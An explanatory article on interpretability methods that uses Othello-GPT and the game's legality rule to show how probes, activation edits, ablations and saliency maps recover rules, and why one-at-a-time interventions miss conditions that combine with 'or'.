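# Extracting Interpretable Rules from Neural Networks with Intervention Experiments

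## The legality rule of Othello and the network that learned it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large collection of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the steps the trained network follows, so interpretability research tries to recover them, ideally as if-then rules that a person can read and check. One way to look for such rules is to run the network on an input, change some of the intermediate numbers it computes, and compare the new output with the original. If the output changes, the altered numbers had some effect on it.

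The reverse inference is much less safe. When several conditions are each sufficient on their own to produce an output, removing one doesn't change the output, so an experimenter who changes one condition at a time may conclude that none of them matters. How much of a rule an experiment can recover therefore depends on how the rule combines its conditions with "and" and "or". The board game Othello has a short, fully known rule for legal moves that uses both. A network called Othello-GPT learned to follow that rule from lists of moves alone, and researchers have used the network as a test case since 2022.

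### The rules of the game

Two players, Black and White, share a board of eight columns (A to H) and eight rows (1 to 8), and a stock of discs that are black on one side and white on the other. White starts with discs on D4 and E5, Black starts with discs on E4 and D5, and Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player moves by "outflanking", which means placing a disc so that a row of one or more opposing discs has a disc of the player's own colour at each end. The player then turns over all the discs that the move outflanks, in every direction. Players may not skip over a disc of their own colour to outflank opposing discs beyond it. A player who can outflank a disc must move, and otherwise forfeits the turn. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

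Under the US Othello Association's *Tournament Rules*, a move is legal if the square is vacant and, "in at least one direction", the new disc and an existing disc of the same colour bracket an unbroken line of opposing discs. The bracketing condition is an "or" across directions and, within each direction, an "and" across squares, since every square along the line has to hold a disc of the right colour.

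A few opening moves illustrate both. Black opens on C4, which traps the white disc on D4 against the black disc on E4. White can now answer on C3, because D4 next to it is black and E5 beyond that is white. If White does so and Black replies on D3, White has exactly two legal moves, E3 and C5, and each is legal along two lines. From E3, one line runs left through the black disc on D3 to the white disc on C3, and another runs down through the black disc on E4 to the white disc on E5. Either line alone would make the move legal. This situation arises on the fourth move of the game, so it is not unusual.

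### Legality as a formula

An unbroken line of opposing discs that starts next to an empty square and ends in one's own disc is a board pattern. For a square s, a direction d and a number n of opposing discs, the pattern is:

pattern(s, d, n) = theirs(s + d) AND theirs(s + 2d) AND … AND theirs(s + nd) AND mine(s + (n + 1)d)

Here s + d means the neighbouring square in direction d, s + 2d the one after it, and so on. The whole rule is then:

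legal(s) = empty(s) AND [pattern 1 OR pattern 2 OR … OR the last pattern that fits on the board]

A conjunction is an "and" of conditions, and it is true only if all of them are true. C3 was legal on White's first turn because of a conjunction of three conditions: C3 is empty, D4 is theirs, and E5 is mine. A disjunction is an "or" of conditions and needs only one of them to be true, as with the two lines from E3. Copying the condition "s is empty" into every pattern turns the formula into an "or" of "ands", which is called disjunctive normal form (DNF). Each "and" in the Othello formula has between three conditions (the empty square, one opposing disc, and one's own disc) and eight (a line that crosses the entire board).

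The formula has no separate clause for whose turn it is, because "mine" and "theirs" already indicate this. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) split the rule into three requirements: an empty square, a flanked line, and the right player to move. They note that moving out of turn is a special case of failing to flank a line, since such a move would have been legal for the opponent.

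Three lines run from a corner across the board, each with seven squares beyond the corner. Each line can hold one to six opposing discs followed by one of the player's own, which gives six patterns per line and 18 for the corner. In general, a direction with k squares beyond the starting square gives k − 1 patterns, or none if k is less than two.

| Squares | Number of squares | Patterns from each | Total |
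|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 4 | 18 | 72 |
| Other squares on the edge | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Second ring from the edge | 20 | 15 | 300 |
| Third ring from the edge | 12 | 17 | 204 |
| Centre | 4 | 19 | 76 |
| Whole board | 64 | | 1,036 |

Of the 1,036 patterns, 76 can never apply in play because they are for moves to the four centre squares. Those squares hold discs from the start, and discs are never removed. The other 960 patterns cover the 60 playable squares, with 15 to 18 for each.

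At most one pattern can hold in each direction. For example, if the line running right from a square has two opposing discs and then one's own, it cannot also have three opposing discs and then one's own. A square in the third ring can therefore be legal for up to eight reasons at once, and a corner for up to three.

### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built Othello-GPT to find out whether a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence would develop some internal account of what produces the sequence. The network is a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It takes in a series of symbols, or tokens, and outputs a probability for each possible next one. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and a game is a list of these tokens. The network never receives a picture of the board,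 the colour of a disc or a statement of the rules. The input also doesn't show which squares are neighbours, because the tokens are index numbers whose internal representations start out random.

Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained the main version of the network to predict each next move. They trained another version on about 140,000 human championship games. They describe the random games as a uniform sample of the endpoints of the game tree, the branching diagram of all possible games, while Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, describes them as uniformly random legal play. These descriptions differ slightly, because sampling endpoints uniformly would favour moves that open up more continuations. Garg's description fits the trained network better, since the network gives each of K legal moves a probability of about 1/K and illegal moves a probability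 of about zero, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025).

In the position after C4, C3 and D3, then, E3 and C5 should each get about one half.

The target does not depend on how many patterns support a move, so a square that is legal along two lines gets no more probability than one that is legal along a single line.

Li and colleagues checked whether the network's most probable move was legal in games that were not in its training data. The move was illegal 0.01% of the time. The error rate was 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network.

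There are far too many possible games for the network to have stored them all, but Li and colleagues also tested directly whether memorization could explain its performance. Black has four possible opening moves, which they label C5, D6, E3 and F4 (a mirror image of the official C4, D3, E6 and F5). They removed every game that opened on C5, a quarter of the game tree, from the training data and trained a new network on 20 million games from the rest. Its error rate on games that opened on C5 was 0.02%, which memory for sequences cannot explain, because none of those sequences appeared in training. The test is limited, though, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so some positions from the missing quarter will have appeared in training.

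Later tests found that the network is less reliable right after forfeited turns and near the end of the game. Garg ran the released network on 1,000 new random games and found that its top prediction was legal at 58,958 of 58,992 positions, or 99.94%. Right after a forfeited turn, the figure fell to 98.67%. The list of moves doesn't record forfeits, so nothing in it marks the break in the usual alternation of colours. Cao and colleagues used a stricter measure, the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves, which can be above zero even when the top prediction is legal. This total stays low for most of the game but rises to 7.1% by move 58.

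### What there is to measure and change

An activation is a number that the network computes while processing a particular input, so activations differ from game to game, whereas weights stay fixed after training. Othello-GPT computes its activations in eight successive stages, called layers. For each move in the list, it keeps a running record of 512 activations, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a final step turns these 512 numbers into scores for the 60 squares. So after the moves C4, C3 and D3, everything the network uses to favour E3 and C5 has to pass through the record for the third move.

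Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier moves in the list. The second consists of 2,048 neurons, each of which combines the 512 numbers into a single activation. For instance, a neuron might be strongly active whenever a certain diagonal makes C3 legal. Singh and colleagues found many neurons that respond to roughly this kind of pattern.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. One candidate is "D4 holds an opponent's disc". To look for a feature, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the activations. The result depends a good deal on which property they choose. When Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, linear probes (which only take weighted sums of the activations) were wrong more than 20% of the time at every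 layer, while more flexible probes got the error down to 1.7%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) changed the categories to mine, yours and empty, from the viewpoint of the player to move, which are the categories the legality formula uses. With these categories, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy.

A high probe score can mislead, because some of the answer may be easy to get from the input. Garg calculated that one could predict the board with about 80% accuracy from a record of who placed each disc, ignoring flips. The linear black-and-white probe scored 74%, below that baseline, so it gives no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for mine, theirs and empty reached 99% in Garg's own run, against a baseline of 81%, and explaining that result requires an account of flipping.

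A probe cannot show whether the network uses the information. Testing that requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations partway through a computation. On White's first turn, for example, C3 is legal only because D4 is theirs and E5 is mine. A researcher can alter the activations until the probe classifies D4 as White's own disc, run the remaining layers, and check the probability of C3. If the network relies on this part of its internal board, that probability should drop to nearly zero. Li and colleagues made such edits, and the network's predictions mostly changed to match the edited board.

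Ablation is a cruder intervention that switches a component off by setting its activation to zero or to an uninformative value such as its average. Ablating the supposed C3 neuron should lower the probability of C3 in positions where that diagonal makes the move legal, but have little effect where a row makes it legal.

### Why a known rule helps, and where it stops helping

With most networks, a researcher who extracts a rule has nothing to check it against, so a formula may fit the examples at hand and still be wrong. In Othello, anyone can compute the legal moves for any position, including positions that no game could reach, and can check which of the 960 patterns a method has recovered. Singh and colleagues recommend the network because it is complex enough to be interesting and the game's logic gives researchers something definite to look for. They also describe individual neurons in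 DNF, the same form as the rule.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks of the same design on altered versions of Othello. In one, players turn over only the outermost two discs of a flanked line, but the test for a legal move is unchanged. In another, a move is legal if it touches at least one disc of the player's own colour, and flanked discs are removed from the board. This legality rule is still a disjunction, but a shallow one, with at most eight neighbours to check and no long lines. The networks trained on a single game scored between 0.988 and 0.997 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the correct probabilities. If a method reported long flanking patterns in the network trained on the neighbour rule, its results would reflect its users' expectations.

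Although the rule of Othello is known, the network's good predictions do not show which rule it uses internally, because different formulas can give the same answer in every position that occurs. As a trivial example, deleting the 76 centre patterns changes no legal moves. Other formulas may agree with the true one only most of the time, which is enough for a low error rate. If a method returns a formula other than the textbook one, either the method has failed or the network works differently.

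In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested both of Li and colleagues' networks on pairs of openings that reach the same board by different moves and so should allow the same continuations. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00, although its top-ranked move is legal about 95% of the time. The championship network's predictions for a given board evidently depend on the moves that led there, so a rule stated purely in terms of the board cannot describe it fully. For the random-game network, the textbook rule is a reasonable first guess, though the test examines only the network's outputs, not how it computes them.

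A network doesn't need the whole board to get the moves right. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took Mamba models, sequence networks with a different design from the transformer, that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them further to output the board. The boards often contained errors, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the true one. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board to determine which moves were legal.

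Othello-GPT shows signs of a second method, which finds legal moves without first computing the whole board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the complete board could be read off correctly with the earliest at which the legal moves could. If the network always derived the moves from the board, the board would come first. From about move 30 onwards, the moves often came first, and increasingly so towards the end of the game. This remained true when they required only the squares that make the moves legal to be read correctly. They suggest that simpler cues, such as a square being empty and having the player's own discs around it, may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Yet edits to the internal board still steer the predictions in these late positions, so the network may well be using both methods at once.

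## Changing one square of the network's internal board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses its internal board, Li and colleagues edited one square at a time and compared the network's new predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. A year later, Nanda and colleagues found a much simpler way to make the same edits.

### Editing by gradient descent

Li and colleagues read the board with a nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer. The probe takes x, the 512 activations in the record for the latest move, and outputs the probabilities that each square is black, white or empty. Suppose the probe outputs board B and the researcher wants it to output B′, which differs from B on one square. The loss L is a single number that measures the mismatch between the probe's output p(x) and the target B′. It is high when the probe gives the target states a low probability.

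To train a probe, one holds the activations fixed and adjusts the probe's weights until the loss is low. To edit the board, Li and colleagues held the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

The derivative measures how quickly the loss rises as each activation rises. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple α of the derivative from the activations, which moves each one in the direction that lowers the loss. After several steps, the probe's reading becomes B′.

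A single edit of this kind doesn't last. In one example, Li and colleagues changed C4 at the fifth layer, but at the sixth the probe's output was the original colour again. Each layer draws on the records of earlier moves, which the edit doesn't change, so the square's old state can return. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations at a starting layer and again after the network computed each later layer, through the last. In the C4 example, the network stopped restoring the old colour after the later edits.

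Li and colleagues report the best results from starting the edit at the fourth layer, although an appendix to their paper gives the fifth. In the early layers, the network has not finished computing the board, so there is little to edit. The probe misreads 11.3% of squares after the first layer and 3.4% after the fourth. In the last layers, an edit still changes the probe's reading, but too little computation remains to turn the new board into new moves.

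All 64 squares share the same 512 activations, so an edit to one square could disturb the others. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a penalty to the loss for changes to the other 63 squares. The penalty did not clearly reduce errors. The average number of errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 across nine penalty strengths, compared with 0.22 with no penalty.

### Whether the predictions follow the edited board

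Li and colleagues tested the method on two sets of 1,000 cases, each consisting of an unfinished game, a square and a new state for that square. Legal play could reach the edited boards in one set but not in the other. For an edited board with N legal moves, they took the N squares the network gave the highest probability and counted both the illegal squares on that list and the legal squares missing from it.

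After the edit, the network averaged 0.12 errors for reachable boards and 0.06 for unreachable ones. Without the edit, the same comparison gave 2.68 and 2.59 errors, because the network was still predicting moves for the original board.

These averages imply a high success rate. The network's list and the correct list both have N squares, so each illegal square on the network's list takes the place of a legal one, and any list with an error has at least two. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at most 6% of the reachable cases had any error, and at most 3% of the unreachable ones did.

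The unreachable boards are the harder test, since the network cannot have seen them in training and so cannot be recalling which moves usually follow. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) uses an exhaustive search to decide whether any game of standard Othello could reach exactly the edited board with the same player to move. It reports that every editing method it tried worked about equally well on reachable and unreachable boards.

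Counting errors in a ranked list ignores the size of the probabilities, and a newly legal move might barely make the list. Li and colleagues also measured how far the network's full set of probabilities was from an even split among the legal moves on the edited board, and found a similar pattern.

### Editing by adding a vector

A nonlinear probe turned out to be needed because of the choice of categories. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a neuron in layer 5 that responded to a white disc followed by a black one along a certain diagonal on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. Relative to the player to move, the neuron always responded to an empty square, then an opponent's disc, then one of the player's own, which is one of the shortest board patterns in the legality formula.

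A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "theirs" and White is to move. The same direction in the activations therefore stands for black on one move and white on the next, so no fixed weighted sum of the activations can track a colour across both. A probe with a hidden layer can work out the colour by combining "mine or theirs" with whose turn it is, and Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' probe learned to do this.

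With the categories mine, yours and empty, the linear probes that Nanda and colleagues trained were already 91% accurate at the first layer and reached 99% by the fifth. Such a probe has a list of 512 weights, w, for each state of each square, and its score for that state is the weighted sum w · x. An edit can then be a single addition:

x′ = x + αw

This raises the score for the chosen state by α times the squared length of w. For example, to turn an opponent's disc on D4 into your own, you add a multiple of the weights for "D4 is mine". Adding the weights for "D4 is empty" erases the disc. Nanda and colleagues added the weights in the same way at every layer and used Li and colleagues' method to score the results.

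| Edit | Method | Average errors after the edit | Average errors without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable boards | Gradient descent (Li and colleagues) | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable boards | Gradient descent (Li and colleagues) | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Change a disc's colour | Adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Erase a disc | Adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.02 | 2.73 |
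| Edit a position after move 30 | Adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.11 | 1.99 |
| Undo a flip | Subtracting a "just flipped" vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.49 | 1.69 |

The edit in the last row targets a different feature. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting that feature for one of these discs should make the network predict as if the disc had not flipped. This often works, but much less reliably than changing the square's state directly.

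Vector addition also fails if it covers too few layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may still use what earlier layers wrote before the edit, or that the network may compensate for the edit, as some language models do after an intervention. Chawla and colleagues, who used the method on their own networks, caution that editing all eight layers may be unnecessary, and leave open how much the network compensates.

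In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) repeated the vector edits on 1,000 new cases and got almost no errors. They tried a range of strengths α for each case, which makes the test easier to pass than fixing one strength in advance.

They also asked whether the 192 vectors (64 squares times three states) are separate. Their alternative probe learns a short vector r for each square and a short vector f for each state. It converts the activations into a matrix M and scores a square and state as rᵀMf. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, this probe is about as accurate as the linear one but has 57.5% as many parameters. The linear probe's vectors can be calculated from it. The network thus seems to represent "D4 is mine" by combining a code for D4 with a code for "mine" that it reuses across the board.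 Swapping one state's code for another on a given square works as well as the ordinary vector edits.

### Readable but unused

Editing a layer can have no effect on the network's output even when a probe at that layer is highly accurate. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, compared two boards reached by different moves from the same position. They edited the activations for one board at a single layer to match the other, and checked whether the network's scores for the next move became similar to those for the other board. This worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers it had no effect, although a linear probe there was 99.5% accurate.

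The network has probably finished using the board by the last layers, so any board information still readable there is left over from earlier computation. This agrees with Li and colleagues' observation that late edits leave too little computation after them. It also means the result is not evidence against the edits that start in the middle layers.

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. A one-layer network predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from it, but editing the board did not steer its predictions. If the edits were made to that layer's output, they were followed only by the final scoring step, which takes weighted sums and cannot check whether several conditions hold together. The single layer must therefore compute legal moves some other way. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer responded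 to edits much like the full-sized one.

The gap between what can be read from a network and what the network uses also appears beyond small networks and Othello. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports only a weak causal link between the board state that can be read from chess-trained networks and the moves they predict.

### How much of the board is easy to predict

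Garg's baseline predictor gets about 80% of squares right even without tracking flips. Much of that accuracy comes from telling empty squares from occupied ones, which takes very little computation because a square is occupied if it is one of the four centre squares or if its token is in the list of moves. On occupied squares, the predictor is right only about 65% of the time.

Garg calls this baseline the floor, and expresses each probe's accuracy as a share of the gap between the floor and a ceiling:

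share = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is 100%, because the moves fully determine the board. The linear probe for mine, theirs and empty covers 92% of the gap between floor and ceiling. A nonlinear probe for black, white and empty, the type Li and colleagues used for their edits, covers only 45%. Much of that shortfall may be due to Garg's smaller training set of about 4,700 positions per square, which left the nonlinear probe at 89% accuracy. Li and colleagues' best probe was 98.3% accurate, which would cover roughly 90% of the gap if the floor is the same for their positions.

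The floor is a check on probes. Garg does not test whether the network uses the board, but the edits do. A network that represented only who had placed each disc would do badly on them, because it would have many colours wrong elsewhere on the board and correcting one square would not produce the right list of moves.

### A second copy of the board

The network might store the board in two places, with the probe reading one copy while the predictions depend partly on the other. An edit could then fail or only partly succeed for reasons unrelated to the rule.

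Singh and colleagues looked for a second copy of the board state in the activations after layer 5. Their linear probe for each square was 99.4% accurate on 10,000 test games. Two directions are enough to separate a square's three states, so they removed everything along the probe's two directions and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was 33%, which is chance if the three states are weighted equally. They presumably were, because a probe that always answered "empty" would otherwise be right about half the time. The first probe could have missed other useful directions, so the drop to chance is good evidence that there is no second linear copy.

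However, the test covers only one layer and one way of recording the board, and a linear probe cannot detect a copy stored in a nonlinear form. Black-and-white probes have already shown how badly a linear probe can fail when the categories are wrong. When the network restored C4 after Li and colleagues' first edit, it most likely recovered the missing information from the records of earlier moves, which attention can read again at the next layer. So even if each record contains a single copy, the network as a whole has enough information to rebuild a square.

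The network may have developed backups because of how it was trained. Nanda notes that Li and colleagues used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so favors networks with backups. In one of Nanda's experiments, the final layer normally lowered the score of a particular move, but lowered it less after an intervention elsewhere in the network. This change offset some of the damage from the intervention.

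### Activations that no game produces

An edit might also produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. The network computes only certain combinations of activations during real games, and an edit can create a combination outside that range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common types of intervention do this, one of which adds an average difference between two classes.

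They illustrate the danger with a tiny circuit of three units, which takes four activations h₁ to h₄. Each unit outputs zero if its sum is negative:

u₁ = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5

u₂ = h₂ − 0.5

u₃ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The circuit outputs A if any unit is active and B otherwise. The natural A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates u₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates u₂. The natural B inputs, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate no units.

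On average, the A inputs differ from the B inputs by (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the answer changes to A, as intended. But the only active unit is now u₃, which no natural input activates. An experimenter who saw only the answer would conclude that the edit had turned a B into an ordinary A.

Adding a vector to Othello-GPT's activations can take them out of their natural range if the vector's strength, α, is too large. Nanda had a similar worry about gradient descent, which is harder to understand than vector addition and powerful enough to push activations far from anything the network normally computes.

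Even so, the Othello results are hard to attribute to an accident of this kind. Grant and colleagues' circuit has only two possible answers, so a stray unit can easily produce the expected one. An edited Othello board has a particular set of legal squares, and the network gets the whole set right in at least 94% of cases. Erasing a disc and changing its colour also lead to different sets, and both edits succeed, which would not happen if they only disrupted the network in a general way.

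The edits are strong evidence that the internal board affects the network's predictions, but they do not show that the network processes an edited square with the same neurons that it uses for a real one. This limitation matters for anyone tracing the rule through the network's parts.

To check an edit, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far it moves the activations, looking for units that become active only after it, and trying it in different contexts. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, in a language model, the edited activations stayed about as close to the originals as natural activations are to each other, and that edits that moved the activations equally far at a neighbouring position in the text had almost no effect. Li, Nanda, Lee and their colleagues compared their edits with making no edit. It would also be useful to compare them with edits of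 the same size in an irrelevant direction.

### Mapping the squares behind a prediction

Once it is possible to edit any square, one can ask which squares a particular prediction depends on. Li and colleagues' method, the latent saliency map, starts with the probability p₀ that the network gives to a chosen move. For each square s in turn, it edits that square, runs the rest of the network to get a new probability pₛ for the same move, and records the difference:

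saliency(s) = p₀ − pₛ

It then restores the original activations and goes on to the next square. A high value means the edit made the move much less likely. The map colours each square by its value.

For the network trained on random games, Li and colleagues found high values on the squares that made the predicted move legal, and lower values almost everywhere else. In the maps for the network trained on championship games, the squares needed for legality usually stood out, but so did many others. Li and colleagues attribute this to expert play, in which a good move depends on the whole board. Less accurate edits may also have contributed, since even their best probe for the championship network misclassified 9.4% of squares.

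The saliency maps depend on both which moves are legal and how many there are. After C4, C3 and D3, White can play E3 or C5, and each should get a probability of about one half. If an edit changes the black disc on D3 to white, E3 loses one of its two lines but is still legal along the other. The edit also makes B5, D6 and F5 legal, so the correct probability for E3 falls to one fifth, and D3 gets a saliency of 0.3.

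Changing D4 instead leaves both of E3's lines intact but makes four other moves legal. The correct probability for E3 falls to one sixth, so D4 gets a saliency of 0.33, more than D3, although D4 plays no part in making E3 legal. The problem is less serious when a move is legal along only one line, because breaking that line reduces the move's probability to zero, and no other edit can lower it more.

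Hazineh and colleagues made similar maps from the network's raw scores, which do not have to add up to one. In their example, edits that should make an illegal move legal raised its score, and edits that should make a legal move illegal lowered it. Working from illegal moves has the advantage that the map can show more than one line that would make a move legal. If a square is one disc short of being legal along each of two lines, completing either line should raise its score.

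Li and colleagues write that their maps capture the "and" within a line, the requirement for both opposing discs and one's own disc at the far end. This is only partly true for longer lines, as they acknowledge. If a player can move to A1 because B1 and C1 hold opposing discs and D1 holds the player's own, changing B1 to the player's colour breaks the line, but changing C1 does not, because A1 and C1 then bracket B1. The map therefore shows nothing at C1, even though the original pattern includes it. Erasing C1 would break the line, so a map made by erasing discs should show B1, C1 and D1.

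Erasing does not help when a move is legal along two lines. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their maps do not show that either line alone would make the move legal. They left open how to recover this part of the rule, even with unlimited interventions.

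## Why changing one element can leave a prediction unchanged

Li and colleagues' saliency maps have gaps for the farther discs in a line and for moves that are legal along two lines. Both gaps come from the rule of Othello and would appear even if the network followed the rule perfectly and every edit worked. The easiest way to see why is to apply the rule directly and check only whether the move is legal.

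### One line

Take the row from A1 again, with opposing discs on B1 and C1 and the player's own disc on D1. Suppose also that E1 is empty and no other line makes A1 legal. Each of the three discs can change colour or disappear.

| Square | Change | A1 to D1 after the change | Is A1 legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Theirs to mine | empty, mine, theirs, mine | No |
| B1 | Theirs to empty | empty, empty, theirs, mine | No |
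| C1 | Theirs to mine | empty, theirs, mine, mine | Yes |
| C1 | Theirs to empty | empty, theirs, empty, mine | No |
| D1 | Mine to theirs | empty, theirs, theirs, theirs | No |
| D1 | Mine to empty | empty, theirs, theirs, empty | No |

Of the six changes, only changing C1 to the player's own colour leaves A1 legal. As long as D1 is the player's own, C1 can be either colour, so it only has to be occupied. Testing that requirement means removing the disc, because changing its colour leaves the square occupied.

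Colour changes miss more discs as lines get longer. In a line of six opposing discs with the player's own disc at the far end, they would identify only the nearest opposing disc and the player's own, and miss the other five. Removing any of the seven would break the line.

If E1 held the player's own disc, A1 would stay legal after D1 changed to the opponent's colour, because the line would extend to E1. Changes can also cancel each other out. Removing D1 makes A1 illegal, but also changing C1 to the player's own colour makes it legal again. So even when one set of changes breaks a prediction, adding more changes may restore it.

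The choice of replacement matters just as much for neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions barely changed the gap. Each neuron's activation is nearly the same on every question, so swapping barely alters it, while zeroing removes a constant that the network relies on. Both results are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes.

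### Two lines

After the moves C4, C3 and D3, White can play E3 along two lines, one running left to C3 and the other down to E5. The squares beyond the lines, B3 and E6, are empty, so neither line can grow if its end disc changes colour. Let a1 stand for "D3 is black", a2 for "C3 is white", b1 for "E4 is black" and b2 for "E5 is white". While E3 is empty, it is legal if this formula is true:

f = (a1 AND a2) OR (b1 AND b2)

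| Discs that change colour | Line to the left | Line downwards | Is E3 legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | Broken | Intact | Yes |
| C3 | Broken | Intact | Yes |
| E4 | Intact | Broken | Yes |
| E5 | Intact | Broken | Yes |
| D3 and C3 | Broken | Intact | Yes |
| E4 and E5 | Intact | Broken | Yes |
| D3 and E4 | Broken | Broken | No |
| D3 and E5 | Broken | Broken | No |
| C3 and E4 | Broken | Broken | No |
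| C3 and E5 | Broken | Broken | No |

None of the single changes makes E3 illegal. Changing one disc at a time would therefore give the same result for D3 as for a disc that has nothing to do with the move. Removing discs instead of changing their colour gives the same table, so a better replacement doesn't help here. E3 becomes illegal only after changing one of the four pairs with one disc from each line.

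Averaging over many combinations does give each disc some credit. Suppose an experimenter changes the four discs one after another in a random order, and gives full credit to the disc whose change makes E3 illegal. A disc's average credit over all 24 orders is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. The first change never makes E3 illegal. The second does if it falls on the other line, which happens in two thirds of the orders, and otherwise the third does. Each disc is equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth, so its value is:

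1/4 × (0 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 0) = 1/4

The equal Shapley values are fair, since the four discs are equally important, but they don't show how the rule combines the discs. Each disc would also get one quarter if the move required all four conditions, if any one of them were enough, or if the lines paired D3 with E4 and C3 with E5.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of changing several components together equals the sum of their single effects plus an interaction term for every pair and larger group. For a pair, the interaction is the joint effect minus the two single effects. If making E3 illegal counts as an effect of 1, then D3 and E4 have an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, while D3 and C3 have an interaction of 0. Two discs interact only if they are on different lines, so the pairwise interactions reveal the grouping. When all four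 discs are changed, the single effects contribute 0, the four pairs that cross between lines contribute 1 each, the four groups of three contribute −1 each, and the full group contributes 1, for a total effect of 1. An experiment that measured only single effects would miss this entire total.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the theory of causation that most intervention experiments assume. On this theory, an effect depends on a cause if it would occur with the cause but not without it, which is the condition ablation tests.

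The test fails for some ordinary causes. If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same time, the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by the test neither rock broke it. This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes are present and each is enough to produce the effect. In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's gets there. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, so by the test Suzy's rock didn't break it.

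E3 is a case of overdetermination, because both lines are complete at the same time. The row from A1 looks more like preemption. The opposing disc on C1 prevents the shorter line, which replaces the longer one when that disc changes colour.

Mueller writes that in preemption, ablation would find the first cause but miss the backup. That is true only if the backup makes up for only part of the loss. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* that with a perfect backup, such as Billy's rock, removing either cause leaves the outcome unchanged.

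It is less clear how often this happens in networks. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls overdetermination, or redundancy, ubiquitous in biological and artificial networks. Mueller also considers redundancy very common, partly because engineers can delete many of a network's weights without much loss in performance. But a network can have spare capacity without having two components that are each sufficient for the same output. Mueller acknowledges that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although researchers had found backup components. In Othello, a move's legality is overdetermined whenever two lines support it, but this doesn't establish whether the network has redundant components.

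Mueller objects to accepting a few missed causes in exchange for a method that needs little computation. The omissions may be systematic, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. In Othello they would certainly be systematic, since they would occur for moves that are legal along several lines.

Mueller also recommends more diverse inputs, which would help a great deal in Othello. Single changes don't reveal the left line from E3 in this position, but they would in any position where it is the only line that makes E3 legal. A researcher who knows the rule can pick such positions, but one who doesn't would have to find them by chance. If two sufficient causes always occurred together, no choice of natural inputs would separate them.

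### Parts of a sufficient condition

Philosophers have proposed broader definitions of a cause. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) considers a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was sufficient for the fire only in combination with nearby flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler, and it was a necessary part of that combination. The combination itself was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

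Mackie writes the complete conditions for a result in disjunctive normal form, as "ABC or DEF or GHI". Each group is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that it is enough by itself and has no unnecessary members. For E3, one group is "E3 is empty, D3 is black, C3 is white" and the other is "E3 is empty, E4 is black, E5 is white". All four discs are therefore INUS conditions for the move to be legal.

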